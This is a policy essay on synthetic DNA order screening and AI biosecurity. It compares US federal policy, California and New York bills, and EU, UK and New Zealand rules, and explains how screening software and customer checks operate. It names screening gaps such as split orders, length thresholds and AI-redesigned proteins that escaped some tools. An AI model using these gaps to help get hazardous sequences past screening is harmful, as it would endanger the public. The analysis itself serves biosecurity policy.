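# Can a patchwork of national laws make AI biosecurity screening effective?

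## DNA orders, AI models and the points where screening happens

Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA that a company makes from a written sequence of chemical letters instead of copying it from an organism. A researcher sends the sequence to the company, called a provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use these products to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests and to re-engineer microbes. But some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, and a person with enough skill could use them to make an agent that no authority would let them have. Many providers therefore check what an order contains and who placed it before they make anything.

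These checks are part of biosecurity, the effort to keep people from deliberately creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. AI models have complicated that effort because they can now explain laboratory methods and design new proteins, so some developers put safeguards on the models as well.

### What happens to an order

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes how a purchase usually works. The customer opens an account, and the provider verifies their identity and makes some other basic checks on them. When an order comes in, the provider looks at the payment method and delivery address (many will not ship to a post office box or a home) and runs the sequence through screening software. Production goes ahead unless something is flagged, in which case a member of staff asks who will use the material and for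 what, and the provider then fills or refuses the order.

The person who pays for DNA is not always the person who will use it. Some companies buy for clients they prefer not to name, research groups share purchasing accounts, and scientists pass material to colleagues without paperwork. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so nothing ships and no provider sees the finished product. The manufacturer therefore has to vet the machine's buyer and build sequence screening into the machine.

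### Checking the sequence

Sequence screening compares an ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* how one tool, the Common Mechanism, does this. It is free software from an international group of experts.

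The software first compares the order with a database of sequences that researchers have tied to toxicity or disease. It then searches public databases for the organism whose DNA or protein is the closest match, and checks whether that organism is on government control lists. If the closest match is a regulated virus, the software flags the order. For bacteria, it takes the further step of clearing the genes that keep any cell running, because dangerous bacteria share these with harmless relatives. Some of the remaining genes from regulated organisms have no known function, and the provider decides how much further to investigate them. Clearing harmless genes matters commercially because each false alarm takes up a specialist's time, which has not fallen in cost nearly as fast as DNA.

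The definition of a sequence of concern is not fully settled. In 2010 the US health department limited the term to sequences unique to organisms and toxins on two existing government lists. Commenters wanted a broader definition, but the department answered in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) that nobody could yet write clear criteria for danger outside those lists. This was a fair reading of the science at the time, because a gene's presence does not reliably predict how an organism will behave. Two providers using the same list will also flag roughly the same orders. However, a list lets through harmful sequences from unlisted organisms. In 2023 the department widened the definition to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated agent.

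### Checking the customer

People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests order pathogen sequences for good reasons, so a match is not evidence of bad intent. HHS described sequence screening as "simply a trigger for further customer screening". In difficult cases, the decision therefore depends on customer screening, which checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.

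Customer screening is the weaker half of the system. Rose and colleagues found no agreed definition of a legitimate customer, so it is unclear, for example, whether a scientist needs earlier publications on the organism or whether company registration is enough for a new diagnostics firm. Providers mostly decide case by case, which requires expertise that small companies may struggle to afford. One proposal is to have a second person, ideally the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, confirm that the work has approval.

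Edward You represented the FBI in the work on the 2010 guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that the drafters asked what people were ordering and with what intent. They built lists and screens for the first question, where their expertise lay, and did much less about the second.

### Why the order is a control point

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) separates the risk at the design stage from the risk at the synthesis stage, because a design becomes biological material only when somebody makes it. Controlling the information itself would be hard, since scientists publish the genomes of most pathogens for public health reasons. But making the molecule still requires either a provider or a machine, which gives someone the chance to refuse.

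The idea of screening DNA orders dates from the early 2000s. In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Virologists already knew how to recover the virus from cloned genetic material, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Stony Brook work changed the policy debate because the team needed no live virus, only published sequence data and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. Securing existing stocks of a virus would therefore no longer be enough to prevent misuse. In 2006 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended common screening standards for DNA orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, still treat synthesis as the key point for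 intercepting misuse.

Some people doubt that screening DNA orders matters much. Buying DNA is one early step in a long process, there are other ways to get a pathogen, and much of the skill involved is tacit, meaning that people learn it at the bench and not from a manual. Epstein and colleagues report that some specialists regard screening requirements as largely performative, while others expect AI to put engineered pandemics within reach of a malicious person and want screening everywhere. The disagreement is mostly about how many people could do anything dangerous with the DNA once it arrived. If very few could, screening stops very few attacks, but AI might change how many can.

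### Two ways AI enters

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished large language models from biological design tools, and much of the later discussion uses this distinction. Large language models, the general systems behind chatbots, can explain, plan and troubleshoot, so they may lower the barriers to misuse for people without training. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Their danger is more that they raise the ceiling of harm, by helping a capable user make something worse than what occurs in nature.

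The evidence on chatbots is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomized trial with 153 participants in which language models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, though novices who used them did get somewhat further along. In another study, of eight sets of computer-only tasks, novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models seem to help with knowledge well before they help with hands-on work. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do today. At least one group of researchers also argues that such trials understated the risk from the start.

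Design tools have advanced quickly too. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Researchers used one family of these tools to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Their sequences differed substantially from those of known viruses. However, Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing in the laboratory that it worked.

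The two roles have since begun to merge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a general-purpose OpenAI model, released to a limited group in June 2026, that could reproduce published biological AI tools and run protein-design workflows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, presents laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's general-purpose models bound to five different targets. A rule written only for specialized biological models would not cover such models.

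The distinction between the roles still matters because they affect different parts of screening. A model that explains and plans may increase the number of people who can use a dangerous order, which makes it more important to know who the customer is. A model that designs can produce a working sequence with little resemblance to anything known, which makes it hard to detect with software that looks for resemblance.

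### Two places for a safeguard

"AI biosecurity screening" here covers safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders. AI developers can leave hazardous data out of training, limit who gets access to their models, or block dangerous requests and outputs. DNA providers screen sequences and customers.

Screening by DNA providers and safeguards on AI models can't replace each other. A provider's check applies to any sequence, including one that someone copied from a public database without using AI, but it does nothing about an order that goes to a company with no checks. A safeguard on a model acts earlier, before there is anything to order. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer no longer controls the copy.

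### How voluntary screening began

Companies started screening before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, an American provider, was among the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law restricts most tightly.

In June 2006, a reporter for the British newspaper *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless and 78 letters long, out of a genome of about 185,000, but the story was embarrassing. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

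By 2009 the industry was arguing over how much screening to pay for. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would review doubtful matches. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the automatic version would catch less than many companies' existing screening, and its backers withdrew it within months.

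In November 2009 five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Under its Harmonized Screening Protocol, members screen every gene order and every customer, send possible pathogen matches to a human expert, and keep records for eight years. The founders said in their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that together they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure was the companies' own estimate, and it doesn't measure the share of providers that screen or the share of orders screened.

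The US health department published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC announcement and a final version in October 2010. According to the legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), no national government had issued screening guidance before. The department asked providers to screen customers and sequences, follow up on any concern, and contact the authorities if the concern remained. These steps were voluntary, but a 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found widespread compliance.

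Two later events led to stricter standards. In 2017 the IGSC updated its protocol around a shared database of regulated pathogens. In January 2018 Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which many had thought infeasible because its genome is so large. US officials began revisiting the 2010 guidance that year, let the effort lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in October 2023. The comparison below draws on Epstein and colleagues and, for the three-year transition, on Wheeler and colleagues.

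| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
| Shortest stretch to check | 200 letters | 50 letters, after a three-year transition |
| Sequences of concern | Those unique to listed agents | Also those from unlisted organisms that contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Who should act | Providers | Also resellers, research institutions, users and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

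The consortium also grew. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), it had 23 members by 2022. By 2024, its members had headquarters in seven countries, including China, Japan and the United States. It still has most of the world's capacity, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But membership was voluntary, and companies that stayed out saved the cost of screening. In September 2024, Rose and colleagues wrote that no country required providers to screen their orders. Several governments have since drafted or proposed binding rules.

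### Checks that stop at a border

In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the 2010 guidance, the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) gave several reasons for keeping the guidance voluntary. The science was moving fast, and regulations take a long time to write and change. US regulations would also cover only US providers, "whereas providers exist all over the world", and the office hoped that providers abroad might be more likely to follow voluntary guidance.

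That difficulty has grown since. A customer in one country can use an AI model from a second to design a sequence, then order the DNA from a provider in a third. Kato and colleagues observe that the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how risky it is. A state can legally require model developers or DNA providers to screen, but that duty binds mainly the companies within its reach, while models, DNA and buyers all cross borders. Can separate national laws, each with its own scope and enforcement, still make screening effective?

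## What national laws and policies require

As far as published surveys show, no country yet legally requires all its providers to screen. In a list of government policies published in October 2026, Mehta and Hopkins found guidance, funding conditions and unfinished bills. The United States has since gone furthest, with a federal policy that government-funded researchers must follow and that takes full effect in October 2027. California has passed a law covering DNA sold to any customer in the state. The European Union and New Zealand are considering mandatory rules, and the United Kingdom has voluntary guidance.

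Some of these rules bind the provider regardless of who the customer is. Others are conditions on the customer's funding, so they create no new duty for a company that never sells to funded researchers. The US government has so far relied on funding conditions, probably because an administration can attach them to grants without waiting for Congress.

### The 2024 framework

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 US federal actions on DNA screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most of the 18 are reports, letters, strategies or bills that have not become law. Only one, the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, changed what researchers could buy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released it on April 29, 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone with federal life-science research funding had to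 buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers from companies that followed the framework.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), an analysis of a state bill that borrows the framework's terms, those companies had to screen orders for sequences of concern, check that customers who ordered such sequences were legitimate, report orders that looked illegitimate, keep records and protect their data. They also had to attest to all this, either on a public website or in a statement they gave the funded customer and the funding agency on request.

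At first the framework covered only sequences of 200 letters or more. On October 13, 2026, the threshold was due to fall to 50, and providers would also have to look for short pieces that a single customer could assemble into a sequence of concern. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that providers could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, and could exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

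The framework relied mainly on attestation, the provider's own word. It also rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and Mehta and Hopkins write that this called the framework's standing into question.

Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, on the safety and security of biological research retained screening but told agencies to revise or replace the framework so that enforcement was stronger. It also told them to consider requirements for buyers without federal funding. The agencies missed the August deadline, and the replacement did not appear for another 15 months. In the meantime, funded laboratories had only the 2024 framework and a notice on the health department's website that a replacement was coming. The date for the 50-letter threshold passed 23 days before the replacement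 appeared.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that wants Congress to go further, describes the policy's main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Under the policy, recipients of federal life-science funding and their subrecipients (organizations that receive part of another's grant) may buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies certified as "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for affected research institutions, adds that the health department will keep a public list of these companies in coordination with the agriculture department. Purchasing offices will then be able to look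 up a provider instead of judging its attestation.

To get on the list, a provider must send orders of 50 letters or more to a "Screener" that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years, as the industry consortium's members already do. Providers, machine manufacturers and resellers can meet these requirements individually or jointly, so a small provider could presumably rely on another company's screening.

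NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. This could settle the old argument over how broadly to define "sequences of concern", at least for federally funded buyers.

Buyers face heavy penalties. The policy ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason not to let individual laboratories buy DNA themselves.

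Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to a *Science* report relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was glad that the government had begun to act, but he found some key wording vague and worried that someone could split an order into pieces too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only within the United States and that people can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch.

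The same article describes the policy as the first to make federally funded researchers buy from government-approved companies. The government approval is new, but the purchasing condition dates from the 2024 framework. NSTM-6 also adds explicit penalties and tests of whether the companies' screening works.

The policy adds no buyers to those covered in 2024, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside it, although the May 2025 order had asked agencies to consider them. The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so.

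A listed provider may find it simpler to use one procedure for all its customers. Esvelt hopes that providers will do this, because it would make DNA harder to get for a skilled person working alone. But NTI reads the policy as allowing providers to skip the checks on private orders. If NTI is right, the policy directly covers only a group of buyers, most of whom work in institutions with biosafety staff, and any protection against a lone buyer with private money depends on what providers find convenient.

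The policy will phase in over 340 days. Once fully in force, it will also supersede the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 voluntary guidance. A later administration could revise the policy without Congress, as this one did when it replaced the framework. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years.

### Bills that would cover private buyers

Only Congress can close most of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on January 29, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The bill defines a "covered provider" as anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids and sells them to people in the United States, or who sells synthesis equipment to people there. This definition applies regardless of how the customer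 is funded or where the provider is based.

The bill leaves most of the detail to the Commerce Department, which would have one year from enactment to write regulations. The regulations would have to include a list of sequences of concern, a fast procedure for adding new ones, and a requirement to verify customers' identity and legitimacy. The bill sets no minimum length for an order. Commerce would also have to set up audits and adversarial tests at random intervals, and review the rules at least every two years.

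One provision would require that providers be able to submit information about suspicious orders, in a form that protects customers' privacy, to a shared system that could detect the divided orders Esvelt worries about. A single provider can't detect an order split among several companies because it sees only its own sales.

Other provisions limit the burden. Providers could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer screening for products that are clearly harmless. A provider that failed an audit would get a grace period to fix the problem. After that, the Attorney General could sue, and a court could order the provider to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

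The bill covers sales to people in the United States, so it would not apply to an American provider's exports. NTI wants a final law to cover providers' foreign customers too. The bill would also replace only voluntary federal guidance. It has no clause that expressly overrides state laws, so it would not automatically create a single rule for the whole country.

S. 3741 went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced. A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31, 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI seems to expect this, since it wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Even on that schedule, binding regulations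 would come in 2028 under the one-year deadline in S. 3741.

A more modest bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has moved further. It concerns the technical standards that screening needs. The House took it up in July 2026 under a procedure for bills with wide support, as the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows, and it reached the Senate on July 21. According to BillTrack50, it would authorize $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate that money, which would help NIST carry out its duties under NSTM-6. Those duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

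### The open letter of June 2026

A public campaign for a mandate came between the two main bills. *Open Letter* (2026), published in the biotechnology magazine GEN, reproduces a letter released on June 3, 2026 that called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed it. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, names more signatories, including Nobel laureates, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

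The DNA companies' support matters more than the AI executives' signatures, because the DNA companies would have to do the screening, while the executives were asking Congress to put a duty on a different industry. The DNA companies do have a commercial reason to want a mandate, since it would impose the cost of screening on competitors that now avoid it. The preamble to NSTM-6 also notes that responsible firms have had to compete with companies that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins think it is unusual for an industry to support binding rules on itself, but they warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might shape the rules in their own favour.

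### California and New York

California has legislated ahead of Congress. A 2022 law required the California State University, and requested the University of California, to develop guidance on buying from providers that guard against misuse. AB 1864, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, goes much further. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), bars providers from producing synthetic nucleic acids in California, or selling or delivering them to a customer there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and post an attestation on a public website. Makers of benchtop synthesizers have a parallel duty.

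The federal framework was a guidance document that listed what providers "should" do. California's statute makes every "should" a requirement and leaves anything "encouraged" optional. It adopts only the September 2024 version, so no later federal revision or successor applies unless the legislature amends the law. The federal government replaced the framework 36 days after the governor signed the statute, so California will enforce a standard that the federal government has dropped.

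The two sets of rules overlap considerably. California delays the framework's 50-letter threshold to October 13, 2027, the month NSTM-6 takes full effect. The important difference is how each establishes that a provider screens. California accepts the provider's attestation and covers every customer in the state, while the federal policy requires verification but covers only federally funded buyers. A provider that sells to a federally funded laboratory in San Diego will have to satisfy both.

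The law does not specify a start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the default rule for California statutes. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues; an earlier version capped them at $1,000. At $5,000 a day, a provider could owe more after 150 days than the maximum S. 3741 would allow against a company.

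The judiciary committee received no timely opposition to the bill, and the Assembly approved the final version by 77 votes to none. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records 47 seconds of discussion before the vote. Two AI policy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The committee's analysis considered whether California could regulate companies in other states. It concluded that the bill should not conflict with the US Constitution, because it treats providers inside and outside California alike and its burden on trade does not clearly outweigh the local benefit.

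Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2021 that would have made providers either join the industry consortium or have the state verify that their screening was equivalent. He objected mainly to how the state would pay for the programme, but he also questioned whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best way to handle an international problem. AB 1864 avoids the expense by using an existing federal document and the providers' own attestations. It does not address his objection to a patchwork, and arguably strengthens it.

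New York came close to passing the New York State Assembly's *Bioterrorism prevention act* (2025), which would require providers to follow state health department regulations on identifying dangerous sequences, screening customers and keeping records. The department would have to draw on accepted industry standards and consider the consortium's protocols. The bill specifies no minimum length and no penalty. Unlike California's, it does not make clear whether a company outside the state that ships DNA into it would have to comply.

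The Assembly passed the bill on March 23, 2026 and sent it to the Senate, where it went to the health committee and no further, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers*. The Senate's version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9279A* (2026), reached the floor calendar. Legislators adjourned on June 5, according to NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026), and neither bill's record shows a Senate vote. Unless legislators return before the end of the year, sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

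### Europe, the United Kingdom and New Zealand

The European Union may adopt the broadest mandate. On December 16, 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the EU. Like S. 3741, it would apply regardless of who funds the customer's research. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit providers according to risk and could impose penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. A company with revenue of €100 million could be fined up to €5 million, several times the maximum in the American Senate bill.

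The proposal is for a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states without separate national laws. National authorities would still enforce it, so companies under the same legal duty could be inspected quite differently. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the text before it can become binding. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

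The United Kingdom's screening guidance, published on October 8, 2024, is for both providers and users of synthetic nucleic acids. It recommends screening sequences and customers, with closer scrutiny as the risk rises. Mehta and Hopkins compare it to the 2023 US guidance. The UK guidance has no equivalent of the US funding condition, so a British university can buy from a provider that ignores the guidance without putting a government grant at risk.

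New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening mandatory and leave a regulator to write the procedures. The bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are much more contentious than screening. The screening requirement is a small part of the bill, and whether it becomes law depends on the rest.

### China, India and other producers

Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy in China or India, and they describe China as the largest market without national guidance. Two large Chinese providers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, attest to following the screening standards of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but their obligation comes from membership in the consortium, not from the state.

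The finding about national policy is tentative because Mehta and Hopkins wrote mainly about the United States. Their table of foreign policies covers only the EU, the UK and New Zealand. It omits Japan, where at least one consortium member is based. A short English-language survey could easily miss a ministry notice or general biosecurity law that places duties on providers but doesn't have "synthesis screening" in its title. No screening mandate in these countries has come to light, but one may still exist.

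### One order under different rules

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Whom and what it covers | Checks | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Purchases with federal life-science funding; 200 letters or more, with 50 due from October 2026 | Sequence and customer screening, reports, records, attestation | Condition of funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
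| US policy NSTM-6 | Purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding; 50 letters or more | Verified sequence screening, customer checks, reports, records for eight years | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility | Phasing in; full force October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All sales to people in the United States; no minimum length in the bill | Sequence and customer screening, audits, surprise tests | Up to $500,000 (individuals) or $750,000 (companies) | In committee |
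| California AB 1864 | Production in California and sales to customers there; 200 letters or more, 50 from October 13, 2027 | Those of the 2024 framework, with public attestation | Up to $5,000 a day | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| New York bill | Providers; no minimum length in the bill | Sequence and customer screening, records | None in the bill | Passed Assembly only |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Screening, with audits by member states | Up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
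| UK guidance, 2024 | Providers and users | Sequence and customer screening | None | Published; voluntary |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private-sector providers; a regulator would set the details | Screening | Not yet settled | Stalled |

Suppose that in November 2027 a customer orders a 120-letter piece of DNA that matches a sequence of concern. The provider is outside the United States and screens orders only when a law or contract requires it, and Congress has not yet passed a bill.

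A university laboratory in Texas with a federal grant must buy from a provider on the government's list, where a verified Screener checks the order. A privately funded start-up nearby can place the same order without this restriction, and no federal policy requires the provider to check the sequence or ask who the customer is.

If the start-up were in California, the provider would have to follow the 2024 framework before delivering anything there, which means screening the sequence, checking the customer and posting an attestation. In September 2027, however, the same order would have fallen below California's 200-letter threshold, and the provider could have shipped it unchecked.

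British guidance recommends that providers screen an order from a laboratory in Manchester, but they can decline to do so. Screening an order from a laboratory in Lyon would be legally required only if the EU had adopted its regulation and the screening duties had begun to apply when the order was placed. No national screening mandate identified so far would cover a customer in Mumbai.

The provider's location can also affect which laws apply. If the provider made the DNA in California, the state's law would apply to all of these orders, including the ones from Texas, Manchester and Mumbai, because the law covers production in the state as well as sales to customers there.

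## How a legal duty becomes a check that is carried out

A company with a legal duty to screen an order may still ship it unchecked, or check it badly. Before the duty can stop a dangerous order, someone has to write a standard that defines which sequences should be flagged, and someone has to build software that meets it. The company then has to run the software on every order, and its staff have to review the orders it flags, refuse the ones they can't clear and tell the authorities.

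Those steps determine what happens to a single order. Records, audits and sanctions usually come too late to stop it, but they give the provider a reason to keep screening when no one is checking. A legislature can require all of this in a few pages, but carrying it out depends on technical agencies, company staff and inspectors, and the law may not fund them.

### Writing the standard

An instruction to look for sequences of concern is too vague to program, so the provider needs a list or a rule for making one. US definitions have changed often. The April 2024 version of the federal framework covered every sequence unique to a regulated agent. According to Epstein and colleagues, the final version that September covered only those genes from regulated agents that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Both versions were narrower than the health department's 2023 guidance. So a careful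 provider could have flagged an order under one federal document and cleared the same order under another.

Without an official list, companies make their own. Wheeler and colleagues warned that a customer could then try several companies, hoping that one would not flag the order.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a screening standard that providers in any country can follow. It covers only orders of double-stranded DNA that are 50 letters or longer, and it requires providers to identify their customers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that no country has to adopt it.

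A provider also needs a way to check whether its software meets the standard. In mid-2024, a working group of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) published a plan for a shared set of test sequences, and it became a separate body that year. By June 2026 it had issued neither test sets nor standards. The group attributed part of the difficulty to governments not having made clear which sequences to flag or how to handle proteins of unknown function.

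NSTM-6, the federal policy of November 2026, makes NIST responsible for settling the list. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would put its list in an annex that the European Commission could update without a new law, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Either arrangement would give companies a single list to follow. But if nobody has the budget to update the list, it will fall behind the science, and providers that follow it will still be fully compliant.

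### Testing the software

NIST has built a benchmark of 200-letter sequences for testing providers' baseline screening. When it sent test sequences to the developers of screening tools without revealing the answers, every tool caught more than 95 percent of those that NIST had labelled as concerning. In most disagreements, one tool differed from the rest. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) attributes the disagreements to differences in method or in how the developers defined a sequence of concern. Some apparent software faults therefore result from the lack of an agreed definition.

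This is a good result for baseline screening. NSTM-6 is more demanding because it starts at 50 letters, and short sequences produce more false alarms. A tool that does well at 200 letters may do worse at 50, so NIST will have to test performance at the shorter length separately.

AI raises a harder problem because proteins redesigned with it can escape some screening tools. A team that included scientists from Microsoft, DNA providers and screening-tool developers showed this in October 2025. The same effort produced a software patch, and Epstein and colleagues report that on a second attempt the patched tools flagged all but 3 percent of the malicious orders. Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which the updated tools still performed differently from one another.

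The quick repair is encouraging, but it happened because the people who found the weakness worked with those who could fix it, and it helps only providers that install the update. The weakness also shows that one successful test cannot settle whether a tool works. A tool that NIST verifies in 2027 could be out of date a year later, so NIST will need money for repeated testing as well as for the first round. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences in particular.

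Mehta and Hopkins argue that standards based on what a sequence can do will hold up better against such designs than standards based on lists. That seems right in principle, but function-based standards are harder to apply, because reviewers already struggle with genes of unknown function, and a new protein may have no close relative that suggests what it does.

Another proposed response is watermarking, in which the developer of a biological design tool would build a faint pattern into the sequences the tool generates, so that screening software could recognize them and perhaps trace them to the tool. But most AI-designed proteins are harmless, so knowing where a sequence came from would not show whether it is dangerous. The watermark would also be missing if the tool's developer had not added one, or if someone had altered an open-weight model to leave it out. Watermarks might be more useful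 to an investigator after the fact than to a provider deciding whether to ship an order.

### Running the software and judging the customer

A provider can have good software and still screen badly. Around 2024, two researchers interviewed 18 companies and found that they differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. Epstein and colleagues write that the researchers blamed these differences on a lack of standardized oversight.

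In May 2024, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues reported a test in which 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 IGSC members, shipped material they should have questioned. The IGSC called the result misleading, arguing that the companies had good reason to consider the customer legitimate and that its members had screened the sequences and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues treat the same result as proof that people can get around current screening.

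The two sides disagree mainly about the customer check, which has no agreed definition of a right answer. A regulator would need to know the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures, since a company whose software missed the order needs a different remedy from one whose staff trusted the wrong person. The test is also only indirect evidence about legal duties, because the companies were screening voluntarily. Still, the IGSC's members had publicly committed to its protocol, which is roughly equivalent to an attestation.

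Qualified reviewers are scarce. When the US health department asked in 2020 how to revise its guidance, respondents said a lack of biosecurity experts was hindering screening. The IGSC's 2024 protocol recommends that providers have enough expertise to understand the details of a customer's research, but a small company may have no one with that expertise. It might approve flagged orders without properly assessing them, or refuse any order that is hard to assess and so turn away legitimate scientists. Buyers will also have more work under NSTM-6, which Esvelt expects to add heavily to the load on institutions' biosafety officers, 王 reports.

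A hypothetical example illustrates how much screening depends on the reviewer. Suppose a tool flags 95 percent of dangerous orders, the provider runs it on 90 percent of all orders, and staff refuse 80 percent of the dangerous orders it flags. If these failures are independent, the provider stops about 68 percent of dangerous orders (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). Perfect software would raise that figure only to 72 percent. If staff instead refused 95 percent of the dangerous orders flagged by the original software, the figure would rise to 81 percent.

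### Reports and records

When a provider refuses an order and tells no one, the customer can try another company that has had no warning. Zakaria and colleagues therefore count it as progress when providers escalate suspicious orders instead of quietly rejecting or filling them.

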